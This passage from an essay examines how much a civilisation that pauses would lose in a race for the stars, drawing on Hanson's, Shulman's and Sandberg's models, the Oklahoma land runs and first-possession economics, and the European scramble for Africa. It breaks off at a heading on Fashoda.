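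A country with 1 percent of launch capacity would have no such margin, and an agreement might be its best protection. Parrack and Davidson suggest that the prospect of American dominance in space could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no race takes place. China would have most to gain from signing before Starship is flying regularly. The United States might prefer to wait, since each launch would strengthen its bargaining position, but a long delay would give China time to build large rockets of its own.

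## Whether the race to the stars punishes a late start

A country that lost most of the solar system might still do better elsewhere, since the Sun is only one of about 10^22 stars within reach. That would depend on whether ships that left late could still find unclaimed stars, and on how much earlier travellers had used up along the way. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models such a race. Hanson wanted to know what alien colonists would do and why astronomers see no sign of them, but he thought the model might also describe our descendants.

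### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, which is a small spacecraft able to build copies of itself, lands at an oasis, develops an industry there and sends out new seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce other property rights against ships moving at a large fraction of light speed. The main quantities in the model are:

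- s, how long a colony stays at an oasis before it launches seeds
- R, the resources it has built up by then, after paying for a launcher
- C, the cost of each seed, which depends on its speed v and its hardness h (how well it survives the journey)
- x, how far each seed flies
- A, how many seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight
- Q, the chance that a surviving seed finds a free oasis.

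A colony launches R/C seeds, of which R/(CA) survive. The frontier moves a distance x between one landing and the next, which takes s + x/v plus the time needed to stop. At the very front nearly every oasis is free, so Q is 1.

The colonists at the front are those who move fastest without dying out. On average, exactly one seed from each of their colonies survives to found another. If more survived, some colonies could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead.

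Suppose ships fly at half the speed of light and collisions destroy half of them every two light years. A colony has the resources for 4 seeds after 10 years and 256 after 20, but only 1,024 after 40 because its growth eventually slows.

| Length of stay | Seeds launched | Distance at which one is left | Flight time | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 4 light years | 8 years | 22% of light speed |
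| 20 years | 256 | 16 light years | 32 years | 31% of light speed |
| 40 years | 1,024 | 20 light years | 40 years | 25% of light speed |

Colonists who stay at each oasis for 20 years will lead the race, whatever they care about. Hanson assumes that colonists differ, that colonies inherit their founders' habits, and that the race lasts for many generations. He does not assume that anyone wants to win. Colonists who stay longer to enjoy an oasis fall behind, and the descendants of those who left settle the next ones.

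Hanson finds that colonists at the front do not launch until growth at their oasis begins to slow, at least if the journey is equally dangerous throughout. Those who fall behind find more oases taken, so they settle for poorer ones and stay longer at each. He cautiously suggests that if our early colonists behaved like those at the front, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed. People who paused but resumed before then would lose little or nothing in the race to the stars, though they could still lose the solar system.

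### How much they burn

The model implies that colonists use up nearly everything that supports fast growth, though it does not give a percentage for the resources they waste. In the example, a colony turns its whole industry into 256 seeds and loses 255 of them to move one seed 16 light years. Hanson shows that almost all the seeds leave at the same time, and that colonists will give up many ordinary seeds for a few tougher ones. If a colony needs a trillion ordinary seeds for one to get through, it would do just as well with a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

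He compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that take too long to exploit, such as much of a star's light or mass, might survive, and a few oases that every seed missed might too. A latecomer would find a region that was nearly empty but stripped of the resources it most needed to grow quickly.

The penalty for restraint depends on how much a colony holds back. If a colony in the example kept half of its resources and launched 128 seeds, its descendants would advance about 5 percent more slowly. If it kept 1 percent, they would advance only 0.07 percent more slowly and would finish the 325,000-year journey across the Milky Way's 100,000 light years about 230 years behind the leaders. In an endless race, even this small difference in speed would eventually remove them from the front.

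### The era in which coordination is possible

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter about the world a million years from now, Hanson argued that the outcome depends on what people do in one "crucial era", which begins when competitive travel to other stars first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is growing or inventing rapidly, richer, more advanced ships can set out later and overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth and invention slow, a fugitive with a long lead has technology as good as everyone else's, so nobody behind can catch or threaten it. After enough different groups have escaped, no central power can control the frontier.

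If a strong government made all colonists share one outlook for a million years, they could expand as slowly as they liked. Without such coordination, Hanson expects colonists at the front to live much as wild animals and the poorest people do today, with almost nothing to spare for luxuries. He thinks there is at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 percent of our descendants.

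Governments could most easily enforce a ban on departures while technology was still improving, because they could send a faster ship to overtake any that had left. After transformative AI, that period might last only years or decades, so a reflection of 10,000 years would continue long after governments had lost this ability.

The chapter also suggests that the race might not leave the universe entirely burnt out. A few colonists might stay at an oasis after the others had left, give up on the race and develop what remained. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis is easier to defend than to conquer, so these settlers could keep it. The race selects only weakly against colonists who leave some of their people behind. The character of most of the settled universe would then depend on which colonists at the front had done so, and a party that set out late would have had no influence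 on that.

### Whether good values slow a civilisation down

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked how much a civilisation would gain in such a race by caring only about expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians, as he called them, want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts, like the competitors of the same name that Carlsmith later described, want only to spread as fast as possible.

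Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well, because they could expand at nearly full speed first and create good lives afterwards. Their probes would have to carry extra instructions for that last step, but these might add only a billionth to the vast store of knowledge that any probe needs to navigate and build an industry. Since most of a probe's mass is not memory, he guessed that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at close to light speed, which is far less than the gap that chance differences in their routes would create.

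He gave two reasons why selection would not slowly eliminate the Eudaimonians. First, probes that check their instructions for errors need not mutate as living things do. Second, the race must end, because the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. A speed difference of one part in a trillion would be decisive over an infinite distance but negligible over ten billion light years. As the last free galaxies filled up, the Eudaimonians could also stop burning resources for speed.

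This is a good answer to the fear that only colonists with empty values can win, but it is less helpful to a party that wants to pause. Shulman's two civilisations leave at the same time, and the Eudaimonians do not have to work out what a good life is before they go. If they spent 1,000 years on that question first, the delay would be 100,000 times as long as the one caused by the extra instructions. They could avoid this by leaving at once and sending their conclusions after the probes.

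### Long jumps and few generations

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations. Colonists who moved 16 light years at a time, as in the example above, would need more than 6,000 generations to cross the Milky Way alone. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed a way to settle every reachable galaxy in only two. Probes would fly to each galaxy directly from the solar system, and their copies would then fly to every star in it. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that long jumps give evolution much less opportunity to change the colonists, though rivals could still compete to launch first and fastest.

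Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in one voyage. His disagreement with Sandberg is therefore partly about engineering, especially whether probes can survive collisions with dust. If a probe hits something fatal once every D light years on average, a sender needs about e^(L/D) probes for one to survive a journey of L light years. For a journey of a billion light years, that is about 22,000 probes if D is 100 million light years, which is feasible. If D is 10 million light years, it is about 3 × 10^43, and colonists would have to make shorter hops.

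Nobody knows how well such a probe could be built. In the admittedly speculative essay *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, Beren (2026) imagines a thin needle with 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload. It would repair itself for billions of years and steer around anything heavy. Beren expects most of these probes to fail, and so suggests sending 100 or 1,000 to each galaxy.

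Stopping along the way could also help. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so a probe launched at half the speed of light would travel 86 percent farther if it stopped every billion years to speed up again. Even so, Sandberg's colonists would go through far fewer generations than Hanson's.

The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* describes a less hopeful possibility, in which probes gather matter and copy themselves as they fly, while whole societies on board keep improving them. The fastest probes would push the matter they used backwards, making it harder for anyone behind to use. The post concludes that colonists might burn much of the reachable universe as rocket fuel.

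Commenters doubted that this would work, since a probe must accelerate any matter it collects to its own speed, which takes a great deal of energy. Detours also take time, and increasing a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed shortens a journey by 0.9 percent, so a route that is 1 percent longer cancels the gain. The author conceded that probes might have to stop for fuel, but thought the stops could be rare enough for the probes to stay fast.

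### How much speed is worth buying

If long jumps are possible, a race may waste very little energy. Beren estimates that launching trillions of probes at 90 percent of light speed would take about 0.1 percent of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years. By a rough calculation, a trillion probes of 50 tonnes each would need about half a year of the Sun's output if the launchers were perfectly efficient.

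The energy a probe needs rises steeply as it approaches light speed. Reaching 99 percent of light speed takes 4.7 times as much energy as reaching 90 percent, and reaching 99.9 percent takes 3.5 times as much as reaching 99 percent. Beren calculates that probes could reach about 72 percent of the greatest possible volume at 90 percent of light speed and 97 percent at 99 percent. Someone with no rivals would therefore have little reason to go any faster.

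A race could push speeds higher, but Sandberg finds that it would use only a tiny fraction of the resources the racers could win. If engineers could turn matter entirely into energy, the resources of one solar system would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe at 96 percent of light speed. (Sandberg gives a tenth of that figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even near the highest speed he considers, at which collisions with faint background radiation begin to create particles, the launches would need the resources of fewer than a hundred million solar systems.

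Sandberg mentions one exception. When two rivals have both reached the highest practical speed, neither can arrive earlier by spending more, but each can send more probes in the hope that one gets lucky. In the simplest economic model of such a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals then each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they use up half of it. At the start they could spend no more than the solar system's resources, which are almost nothing compared with the prize. The waste would be serious only if colonists later used up whole galaxies to win the next ones.

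Sandberg therefore warns against settling space without ground rules, because nobody could enforce them once the colonies had lost contact. But his results favour Shulman's view that expansion alone would leave most of the universe intact.

### Overtaking ships that left earlier

A small loss for everyone could still be a total loss for a party that started late. Sandberg gives a simple test. If the first fleet travels at speed v1 and a second fleet leaves d years later at a higher speed v2, the second arrives first at a distance of L light years when

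L(1/v1 − 1/v2) > d

with speeds measured as fractions of light speed. Suppose the first fleet flies at 0.9 of light speed to a galaxy a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of space, the journey takes about 1.1 billion years. A fleet that leaves 1,000 years late will still arrive first if it is about one part in a million faster. To make up for a single year, it need be only about one part in a billion faster.

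The first fleet takes 11.1 years to travel ten light years, only 1.1 years longer than light, so a second fleet could make up at most 1.1 years, however good its engines were. If it left 1,000 years after the first, it would arrive to find a colony almost 1,000 years old.

For any delay, the first fleet can travel a certain distance before even a pursuer moving at almost the speed of light could catch it. The next table shows how this distance grows with the first fleet's speed.

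| Speed of the first fleet | Safe distance after a 10-year delay | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 10 light years | 1,000 light years | 10,000 light years |
| 90% | 90 light years | 9,000 light years | 90,000 light years |
| 99% | 990 light years | 99,000 light years | 990,000 light years |
| 99.9% | 9,990 light years | 999,000 light years | 10 million light years |

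A late party could also try to gather more resources before the long journey. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends ships to a target 200 light years away at 83 percent of light speed, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group's ships can reach only 55 percent of light speed and would need about 360 years. But if the poorer group first takes over nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster ships, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to spend at least seven years gathering resources, and it loses the race if it spends more than 40.

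The richer group loses here only because it leaves the nearby stars unclaimed, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. If it claims them first, the poorer group lacks the resources to catch up. A party that pauses may be in the poorer group's position, because it is certain to lose the nearby stars, which are also the easiest source of fuel for reaching distant ones.

### The best time to leave

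Waiting can be the right choice even for someone in a hurry. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap": nobody wants to set out for another star if a faster ship is likely to overtake them. He then showed that there is a best time to go. If ships double in speed every h years and today's ships would take τ years, someone who waits t years arrives after

t + τ × 2^(−t/h)

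years in total. At first, waiting another year shortens the flight by more than a year. Later it shortens the flight by less than a year, and travellers who keep waiting arrive later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his example of a journey of six light years. With growth of 1.4 percent a year, travellers would do best to leave in about 635 years, and the flight would then take 145.

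Kennedy thought it would be a mistake to wait beyond this point for a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar travel, he argued that progress adds up across many fields, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. AI that accelerated all research at once would be an exception and bring the best departure date much closer.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles had grown faster than Kennedy assumed, doubling about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that pace, travellers facing a 100-year journey with today's ships would arrive soonest if they waited 33 years and then flew for 22. Waiting would only delay arrival at a star already within about 22 years' travel.

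Speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller also modelled growth in the energy of each launch. For the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, waiting stops being useful once ships can reach about 20 percent of light speed. For the ten nearby systems he studied, the best time to leave comes no more than 25 years after that.

The same method works for distant galaxies. Suppose ships already fly at 90 percent of light speed, and the energy available for each launch keeps doubling every seven and a half years, as Heller's figures imply. The best time to leave for a target a billion light years away is about a century later. Ships that left then would arrive only about five years after a light signal sent when they left, so a ship that left more than about five years after them could not catch up.

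Gas and dust might stop speeds from rising that far. Sandberg calculates that in gas like that between our galaxy's stars, a one-metre cube would get hot enough to melt iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed, while a long, thin probe could reach about 99.995 percent. Over a billion light years, the probe could leave about three million years after the cube and still arrive first. So a late starter could still overtake a rival travelling close to light speed, until both reach the same practical limit. Over short distances, the chance to overtake is negligible well before then.

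Sandberg concludes that rational rivals might all wait until their technology can't improve any further. The richest would then win, because it could copy every rival launch at a slightly higher speed. A weaker group that foresaw this would have a reason to launch early and in secret.

### What a late starter would lose

A party that paused for 1,000 years while a rival flew at 90 percent of light speed would lose every star the rival wanted within 9,000 light years. After a pause of 10,000 years it would lose the whole Milky Way, since no star in the galaxy is more than about 80,000 light years from us. At the end of those 10,000 years, the rival's ships would have reached only about 3 percent of the galaxy's disc, but ships that nobody could catch might already be on their way to the rest.

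Nearly all of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies are much farther away than this, and who reaches them first depends on how fast the rival's first ships are. If the rival leaves before technology is mature, the late party might overtake those ships with better engines and lose only the galaxies near home. It would have to continue its research during the pause and keep enough energy at home for the launches. If the rival's first ships already fly at the practical speed limit, the late party could lose almost all the distant galaxies too.

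Chance would reduce the loss from a late start, but only for short delays. Suppose arrival times at a galaxy a billion light years away vary randomly by about 1,000 years, or one part in a million. A party that leaves one year late with equally good ships arrives first almost half the time. If it leaves 1,000 years late, it arrives first about a quarter of the time, and if it leaves 10,000 years late, it practically never does.

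The second fleet to reach a galaxy would not necessarily lose all of it. *Relativistic Colonization* points out that a probe can spread only a limited distance before its rivals arrive. With a lead of 10,000 years, settlers from a single landing could hold at most about 4 percent of a disc the size of the Milky Way's, and a second fleet that landed everywhere at once could take most of the rest. The first fleet could prevent this by scattering its own probes just as widely.

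A late party would also get whatever the first fleet missed. If the rival sent 100 probes to every galaxy and each probe had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, all 100 would fail at about 0.6 percent of galaxies. The party that paused could still claim those galaxies, about 120 million of them, which is far more than anyone could use during a pause for reflection. Its rival would hold more than 99 percent of the reachable universe.

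## What the American land rushes show about racing for claims

In these models, starting late means losing stars, because whoever arrives first keeps them. The United States gave away much of its western land under a version of this rule, known as first possession. In Oklahoma, it even had settlers race for the land on an appointed day.

### The run of 22 April 1889

The land lay in the middle of the Indian Territory. The Muscogee (Creek) and Seminole nations had ceded it conditionally in 1866, and in early 1889 the American government bought out their remaining rights. The government had already set aside 3.5 million of the 5.5 million acres for other Native nations. That left 1,887,796 acres, surrounded by land where Native people lived.

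Settlers had been trying to get in for years, but the government enforced a kind of pause for a decade. Between 1879 and 1885, three presidents warned that it would remove intruders, with troops if necessary.

President Harrison's *Proclamation 288* opened the land in Oklahoma to settlers at noon on 22 April 1889, with 30 days' notice. Each settler could claim up to 160 acres, a square half a mile on each side. According to the Oklahoma Historical Society's *The Opening of Oklahoma*, settlers who lived on their claims for five years and improved them would own them outright. Anyone who moved in before noon would permanently lose the right to claim any of the land.

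The government reserved two of every 36 square miles for schools, which left room for about 11,100 farms. In popular accounts, some 50,000 people waited at the starting line, but land and census records suggest that far fewer raced for farms. Many newcomers wanted town lots. Harrison estimated that by December about 60,000 people were living in the territory, nearly 13,000 of them in the new towns of Guthrie and Oklahoma City.

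Harrison had not wanted to open the land so soon, because Congress had provided no civil government for it. But several thousand people, many with their families, had already gathered on the border, and he told Congress that delay would have caused them "much loss and suffering" (*State of the Union Addresses of Benjamin Harrison*). A government trying to prolong a pause in space could face similar pressure from companies that had built ships expecting the pause to end.

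### People who were already inside

Soldiers patrolled the border, and the trains that carried settlers in could go no faster than a horse, according to the Oklahoma Historical Society's *The First Land Run*. But some people already had permission to be inside, including railway workers, deputy marshals, mail carriers and the men who hauled timber for the new land offices. Claimants who got in early were called "sooners", and those who had permission to be there were called "legal sooners". *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma* (Chapman, 1957) describes how the legal sooners used their advantage.

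Two federal inspectors counted about 300 people in and around Guthrie before noon, and one of them watched men finish surveying a town there before 11 o'clock. The first person to swear an oath at the Guthrie land office that he had not entered early was himself a sooner. He reportedly had help from a deputy marshal and the official in charge of the register. People could also disagree about when noon was, because railway clocks showed 12 o'clock half an hour before solar noon.

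Alexander Smith, a railway labourer, lived with his family in a tent beside the track at Edmond. At noon, he moved the tent about 150 yards onto the plot he wanted. The local land office accepted his claim, but its superiors in Washington cancelled it, and in 1893 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. The judges reasoned that Congress had meant everyone to start from outside the territory with an equal chance, so even people lawfully inside could not claim land. Before the run, the head of the General Land Office had told a senator that he was inclined to think they could.

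Other disputes lasted longer. Townspeople contested a deputy marshal's claim near Guthrie within weeks of the run, and the claim was still before the U.S. Supreme Court in 1898. Honest settlers also claimed the same plot from opposite sides of a hill, and some people got land by intimidation. Harrison reported that the bloodshed many had feared did not happen. But it still took years to settle who had won, even though the land had been surveyed, there were troops at the border, and courts could hear complaints.

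### Why people arrive too early

The economist Yoram Barzel explained in 1968 why competition can make inventors develop ideas too soon. Haddock applied Barzel's reasoning to land in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986).

Suppose a farmer's labour, tools and animals earn $200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would earn nothing in year 0, but as the population there grows they would earn $100 in year 10, $200 in year 20 and $300 in year 30. The farmer should move in year 20, when the West begins to pay better. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the extra earnings after that date are worth $1,100 in year 20.

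If the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, no farmer can wait that long. Someone who moves in year 19 gives up only $10 of income to win the $1,100. A competitor can move in year 18 and give up $30 over two years, another can move in year 17, and the date keeps moving back until year 10. A farmer who moves then earns $100 less than in the East in the first year, $90 less in the second, and so on. Valued in year 10, these losses total $424, which equals the value of the later gains at that date, so nobody would move any earlier.

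So settlers claim the plot in year 10, ten years before anyone should farm it. The winner ends up no better off than if they had stayed in the East, because the race used up the plot's entire value.

In this example, settlers whose earnings rise by the same amount each year arrive 1/r years too soon, where r is the discount rate. More patient settlers have a lower discount rate and so arrive even earlier, which means impatience does not explain the early arrival.

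| Discount rate | Year settlers claim the plot | Value lost, in year-20 money |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | $300 |
| 10% | 10 | $1,100 |
| 5% | 0 | $4,200 |

Patient settlers care more about distant gains, so they will bear more years of losses to secure them. This suggests that taking the long view would not calm a race for the stars. Rivals who gave later lives full weight, as Ord does, would have more reason to hurry than rivals who thought only about the next decade, if each wanted the stars for their own idea of a good life. The haste comes from the rule that whoever arrives first wins everything.

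The loss is smaller if the competitors are unequal. Suppose one farmer can earn only $150 a year in the East and so would ideally move in year 15. To beat the others, who would come in year 10, this farmer has to move in year 9 but still keeps about 70 percent of what the plot could have been worth. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) describes a similar effect in resources that anyone may use, such as a fishery, where users with low costs still make some profit. A party with a large advantage therefore only has to move slightly before its closest rival would, rather than at the earliest date it could tolerate.

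### How much the races wasted

*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) applied this kind of reasoning to the American frontier. Oklahoma is an unusually good test because thousands of people competed for surveyed plots under known rules. *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) concluded that the competition used up some, and perhaps all, of the settlers' gains from free land.

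In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (2020), Allen and Leonard examined more than 73,000 homestead claims from five runs and a lottery. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or where racing was easier, as the theory predicts, since people should put more effort into speed when there is more to win. This pattern shows that racing used up some of the land's value, but not that it used up all of it.

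Latecomers could also sometimes get land after a run. When the government opened 3.5 million acres of Cheyenne and Arapaho land in 1892, settlers left about four-fifths of it unclaimed. They raced for the best plots, and someone who came a year later could still have had a farm, but probably a poor one.

Some of the early arrivals struggled. In a *Message to Congress Requesting Authority to Provide Relief*, Harrison asked to use about $45,000 left over from a flood relief fund to help the poorest people in Oklahoma. This is consistent with people settling land before it could support them, but one bad harvest can ruin new farmers with little money wherever they settle.

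### Other ways to award a claim

Haddock's preferred remedy is for the government to take title first and auction the land when it becomes worth using. Bidders would pay up to $1,100 for the plot in year 20, and nobody would gain by moving there sooner. The public would receive the value that a race would have destroyed. The United States does roughly this with minerals under its continental shelf. A tax that rose with western earnings could also remove the incentive to race, but officials would have to work out how much of each farm's income came from the farmer's own improvements.

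A third possibility is to let the first arrival keep the land only for a limited time. If title to the plot expired after year 30, a settler's expected gains would be worth about $290 in year 20. Settlers would then come in year 15 rather than year 10, and the loss from farming too early would fall from $1,100 to about $214. Patents work this way, and Haddock accepts time-limited first possession for inventions because nobody can auction an idea that nobody has had yet. He considers first possession particularly wasteful for things people can identify in advance, such as the surface of the Moon. The same reasoning applies to asteroids and nearby stars that astronomers have already catalogued.

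The American government also tried alternatives to land runs. After several more runs, it used a lottery in 1901 to distribute land from reservations in the southwest of the territory, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* also records a later auction. According to HistoryNet, the 1901 arrangements entitled about 4,000 Native people to 160 acres each, and roughly 2.1 million acres went to homesteaders, enough for about 13,000 farms.

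A fast horse does not improve anyone's chances in a lottery. But entering still takes time and money, and so many people may enter that together they waste as much as they would in a race. If it costs $10 to enter a draw for the $1,100 plot, 20 entrants spend $200 between them and 110 entrants spend the plot's whole value. A lottery among a few great powers would therefore waste very little, but it would be hard to persuade the strongest to accept the same odds as the weakest.

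The lottery also left one cause of premature farming in place. Homesteaders had to live on their land to keep it, so a winner who wanted to leave the plot empty for ten years could not. For a pause, this condition matters as much as how claims are awarded. If owners had to build on an asteroid to keep it, they would have to decide what to do with it before they had finished reflecting. An early claim would do less harm if they could leave the asteroid untouched.

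A poor first division of land can last a long time even when owners are free to trade. Georgia opened its land in surveyed lots whose size varied by area. Lot size still determined the size of farms 50 to 80 years later, and the effect took about 150 years to disappear. The poor division lowered land values by an estimated 20 percent in the late nineteenth century.

### What the haste may have bought

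Douglas Allen, one of the economists who studied the runs, thinks the standard account overlooks why the government wanted people to hurry. His *Homesteading and Property Rights* (1991) argues that the United States claimed much of the West before it had secure control of the land. Native nations and other countries disputed its claims, and defending empty land required soldiers. Free land drew many settlers, who secured the claims by living there.

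In the example, letting settlers in at year 10 wastes $424, valued at that date. Keeping the plot empty until year 20 avoids the waste, but somebody has to guard it for ten years. If guarding costs more than about $63 a year, early settlement is cheaper. The same comparison applies to a party that claims a star system and leaves it idle while reflecting. If rivals are likely to challenge the claim, building on the system early may take fewer resources than defending it empty.

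Most homesteading, however, took place in the early twentieth century, after the threat of armed resistance had passed. Allen and Leonard (2022) argue that the government then faced a legal threat, because Native nations could sue over the huge areas it had taken from them despite treaty guarantees. Once settlers had farms on the land, the government could lose a case without having to give the land back. In a later article, they call the surge in homesteading after 1900 a puzzle, because politicians of the time generally thought western resources had become too scarce to give away. Strategic occupation would explain why the government gave the land away anyway.

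On this account, a government may choose a rule that causes haste because the haste is useful to it. That makes the waste harder to prevent, since the government has the power to change the rule but benefits from keeping it. The account also shows that the calculation of waste is incomplete, because the example treats the western plot as empty and leaves out everything the Native nations lost.

Haddock also points out that Native people had possessed the interior of the continent long before any homesteader, but American law did not recognise them as owners and they lacked the force to change that. He calls first possession a civilised form of "mightiest possession", because it works only where somebody is strong enough to enforce it.

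### Settlers had a government above them

The Oklahoma land runs depended on a government with authority over the settlers. It kept most of them out for ten years, chose the day, limited each to 160 acres and took land from some who had cheated. It could also replace the runs with a lottery. The United States and China have no such authority above them in space, so they would have to agree on a rule and enforce it against each other. If either expected to win a race, it would have less reason to agree to an auction or a lottery than the US government did.

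A settler who reached the best plot in Oklahoma got a better farm, but could not use it to take over the rest of the territory. A power that reached Mercury first, by contrast, could use the energy it collected there to claim more, and perhaps to stop others from arriving. Limiting the size of each claim might therefore slow a race as much as changing how claims are awarded, because a small head start would no longer grow into control of everything.

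Even Haddock's auction only shifts the race from settlers to governments when several governments could claim the same land. If owning the title makes a government richer, governments will compete to claim it first, as European governments did in Africa.

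## What the scramble for Africa shows about claiming land early

Between about 1880 and 1914, European governments divided nearly all of Africa among themselves. No authority above them could choose a starting day, limit the size of each claim or evict cheats, as the American government had done in Oklahoma. Europeans controlled 10.8 percent of the continent in 1876 and 90.4 percent in 1900, according to figures by the geographer Alexander Supan, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

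Until then the same governments had mostly held back, which resembled a coordinated pause even though they had not agreed to one. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) describes how traders, missionaries and colonial agents often asked for money to expand inland from their coastal posts. Officials at home kept refusing because they did not want to pay for governing large territories of uncertain value.

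African armies and disease helped to sustain this restraint. According to *The Partitioning of Africa* (Bolt, 2016), between a quarter and a half of Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa died there, mostly of malaria. Quinine, steamboats and better guns then made conquest fairly easy, and the restraint collapsed within a few years.

### Taking land because a rival might

Much of the rush was pre-emptive. States took land they had no use for at the time because a rival might take it instead. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, doubted that colonies were useful. But as Bolt explains, he began to fear that Britain and France would claim the whole continent, and in 1884 he claimed Togo, Cameroon and what is now Namibia.

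Lord Rosebery, the British foreign secretary, defended claiming land early in a speech at the Colonial Institute in London on 1 March 1893. A cable report, preserved in Papers Past's *Imperial Federation*, quotes him on "the necessity of pegging out claims for the future". The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that he had twenty frontier disputes in progress, many about places nobody could find on the maps. He still wanted the empire to expand, because "the world is not elastic".

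The magazine liked the mining metaphor but pointed out that under Australian miners' law, a man who pegs out a claim has to work it or let somebody else "jump" it. It feared that Britain would annex kingdoms and then neither govern nor improve them.

Rosebery was keeping land for later, but he already had a purpose in mind for it. In the cable's summary, he said the British aimed to mould the world according to "Anglo-Saxon ideas". A state that claims land for future generations may already have decided which values they should have.

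### What the Berlin Conference required

Fourteen powers met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885, without any African representatives, and agreed on a General Act. Two of its articles, printed in "The World and Japan" Database's *General Act of the Berlin Conference*, concerned new claims:

- Article 34 required a power that took land or assumed a protectorate on the African coast to notify the other signatories, so that they could raise claims of their own.
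- Article 35 required powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade and transit.

The second duty, which became known as "effective occupation", was weak from the start. Article 35 did not mention protectorates, in which a European state controlled a territory's foreign relations but was supposed to leave its internal government alone. Neither article covered the interior, and Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, notes that little of the coastline was still unclaimed. In their *Appendix for “Endogenous Colonial Borders”*, Paine and colleagues blame British resistance for the vague standard.

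In practice, a power proved its claim by showing a treaty with an African ruler, even if it had no officials there. If the ruler had authority over other rulers, the treaty covered their land too. British agents signed about 0.9 treaties a year between 1808 and 1883 and 59 a year over the next ten years, by Paine and colleagues' figures. The African signatories usually thought they were making pacts of friendship or protecting themselves from attack.

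Historians disagree about whether the Berlin conference mattered. Craven quotes Sybil Crowe, who wrote in the 1940s that the rules amounted to little more than a promise to announce an acquisition after making it. Thomas Pakenham thought the scramble had caused the conference, and that the usual story reverses cause and effect. The legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that the conference gave the partition its legal framework by treating African claims to sovereignty as if they did not exist. The archive of Germany's Federal Foreign Office also considers the conference a key moment, because governments later negotiated borders on the basis of the Act.

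The dates support the sceptics on one point, since governments drew few borders at Berlin and as late as 1887 had claimed only 22 percent of the land more than 300 kilometres from the coast. But before the conference, Britain sped up its treaty-making along the Niger and Germany claimed territory in several parts of Africa, each to strengthen its position in the talks. Announcing a conference on dividing the asteroids might set off a similar rush if governments expected the division to start from what each already held.

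Craven thinks the Act encouraged partition while appearing to oppose it. The powers wanted the Congo basin open to every country's traders, and somebody had to keep it open. They recognised an association controlled by King Leopold II of Belgium, which became the government of the Congo Free State. As Crowe pointed out, the free-trade zone turned into a system of monopolies, and the Congo became the scene of some of the worst brutalities in colonial history. Rivals who appointed a caretaker for unclaimed resources in space would need a way to remove it.

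### Uganda, from a paper claim to a protectorate

Britain acquired its claim to Uganda in an 1890 agreement with Germany. Germany accepted British control there, among other concessions, in return for Heligoland, a small island in the North Sea. Neither government ruled Uganda at the time. The Imperial British East Africa Company, which held a royal charter, sent in Captain Frederick Lugard, who obtained a treaty from Mwanga, the king of Buganda.

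According to Hansard, Parliament's official report, Henry Labouchere, a member who opposed the whole venture, said in a debate that Lugard had got the treaty by threats. The king had fled, and about 300 men, women and children had died by gunfire or drowning. Sir Edward Grey, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, disputed this. The prime minister, William Gladstone, had earlier said much the same as Labouchere, but now left the question open.

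By 1892 the company was nearly bankrupt and wanted to leave. Britain was trying to keep its claim while it decided what it wanted the territory for. The government sent an official, Sir Gerald Portal, to find out what to do. Gladstone listed eleven questions he lacked adequate information to answer, including whether the treaties were valid, what a railway would cost and whether the country could pay for itself.

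Others thought the decision could not wait. One speaker in Hansard quoted a former consul's warning that a rival who controlled the Nile's headwaters could divert the river and turn part of Egypt into desert. Joseph Chamberlain argued that earlier generations had claimed land that looked no more promising, and that Britain now lived on the trade those claims had brought. Sir James Fergusson said, according to Hansard, that Britain could not withdraw "without disgrace".

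Labouchere predicted that the inquiry would make annexation almost certain, because Britain would acquire new obligations while it looked into the old ones. Portal's report was still unfinished in December 1893, and in 1894 Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda. Labouchere was right about the outcome, but the inquiry may not have caused it. Rosebery, who had always wanted to keep Uganda, replaced Gladstone as prime minister that year.

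### Fashoda, where arriving first was not enough

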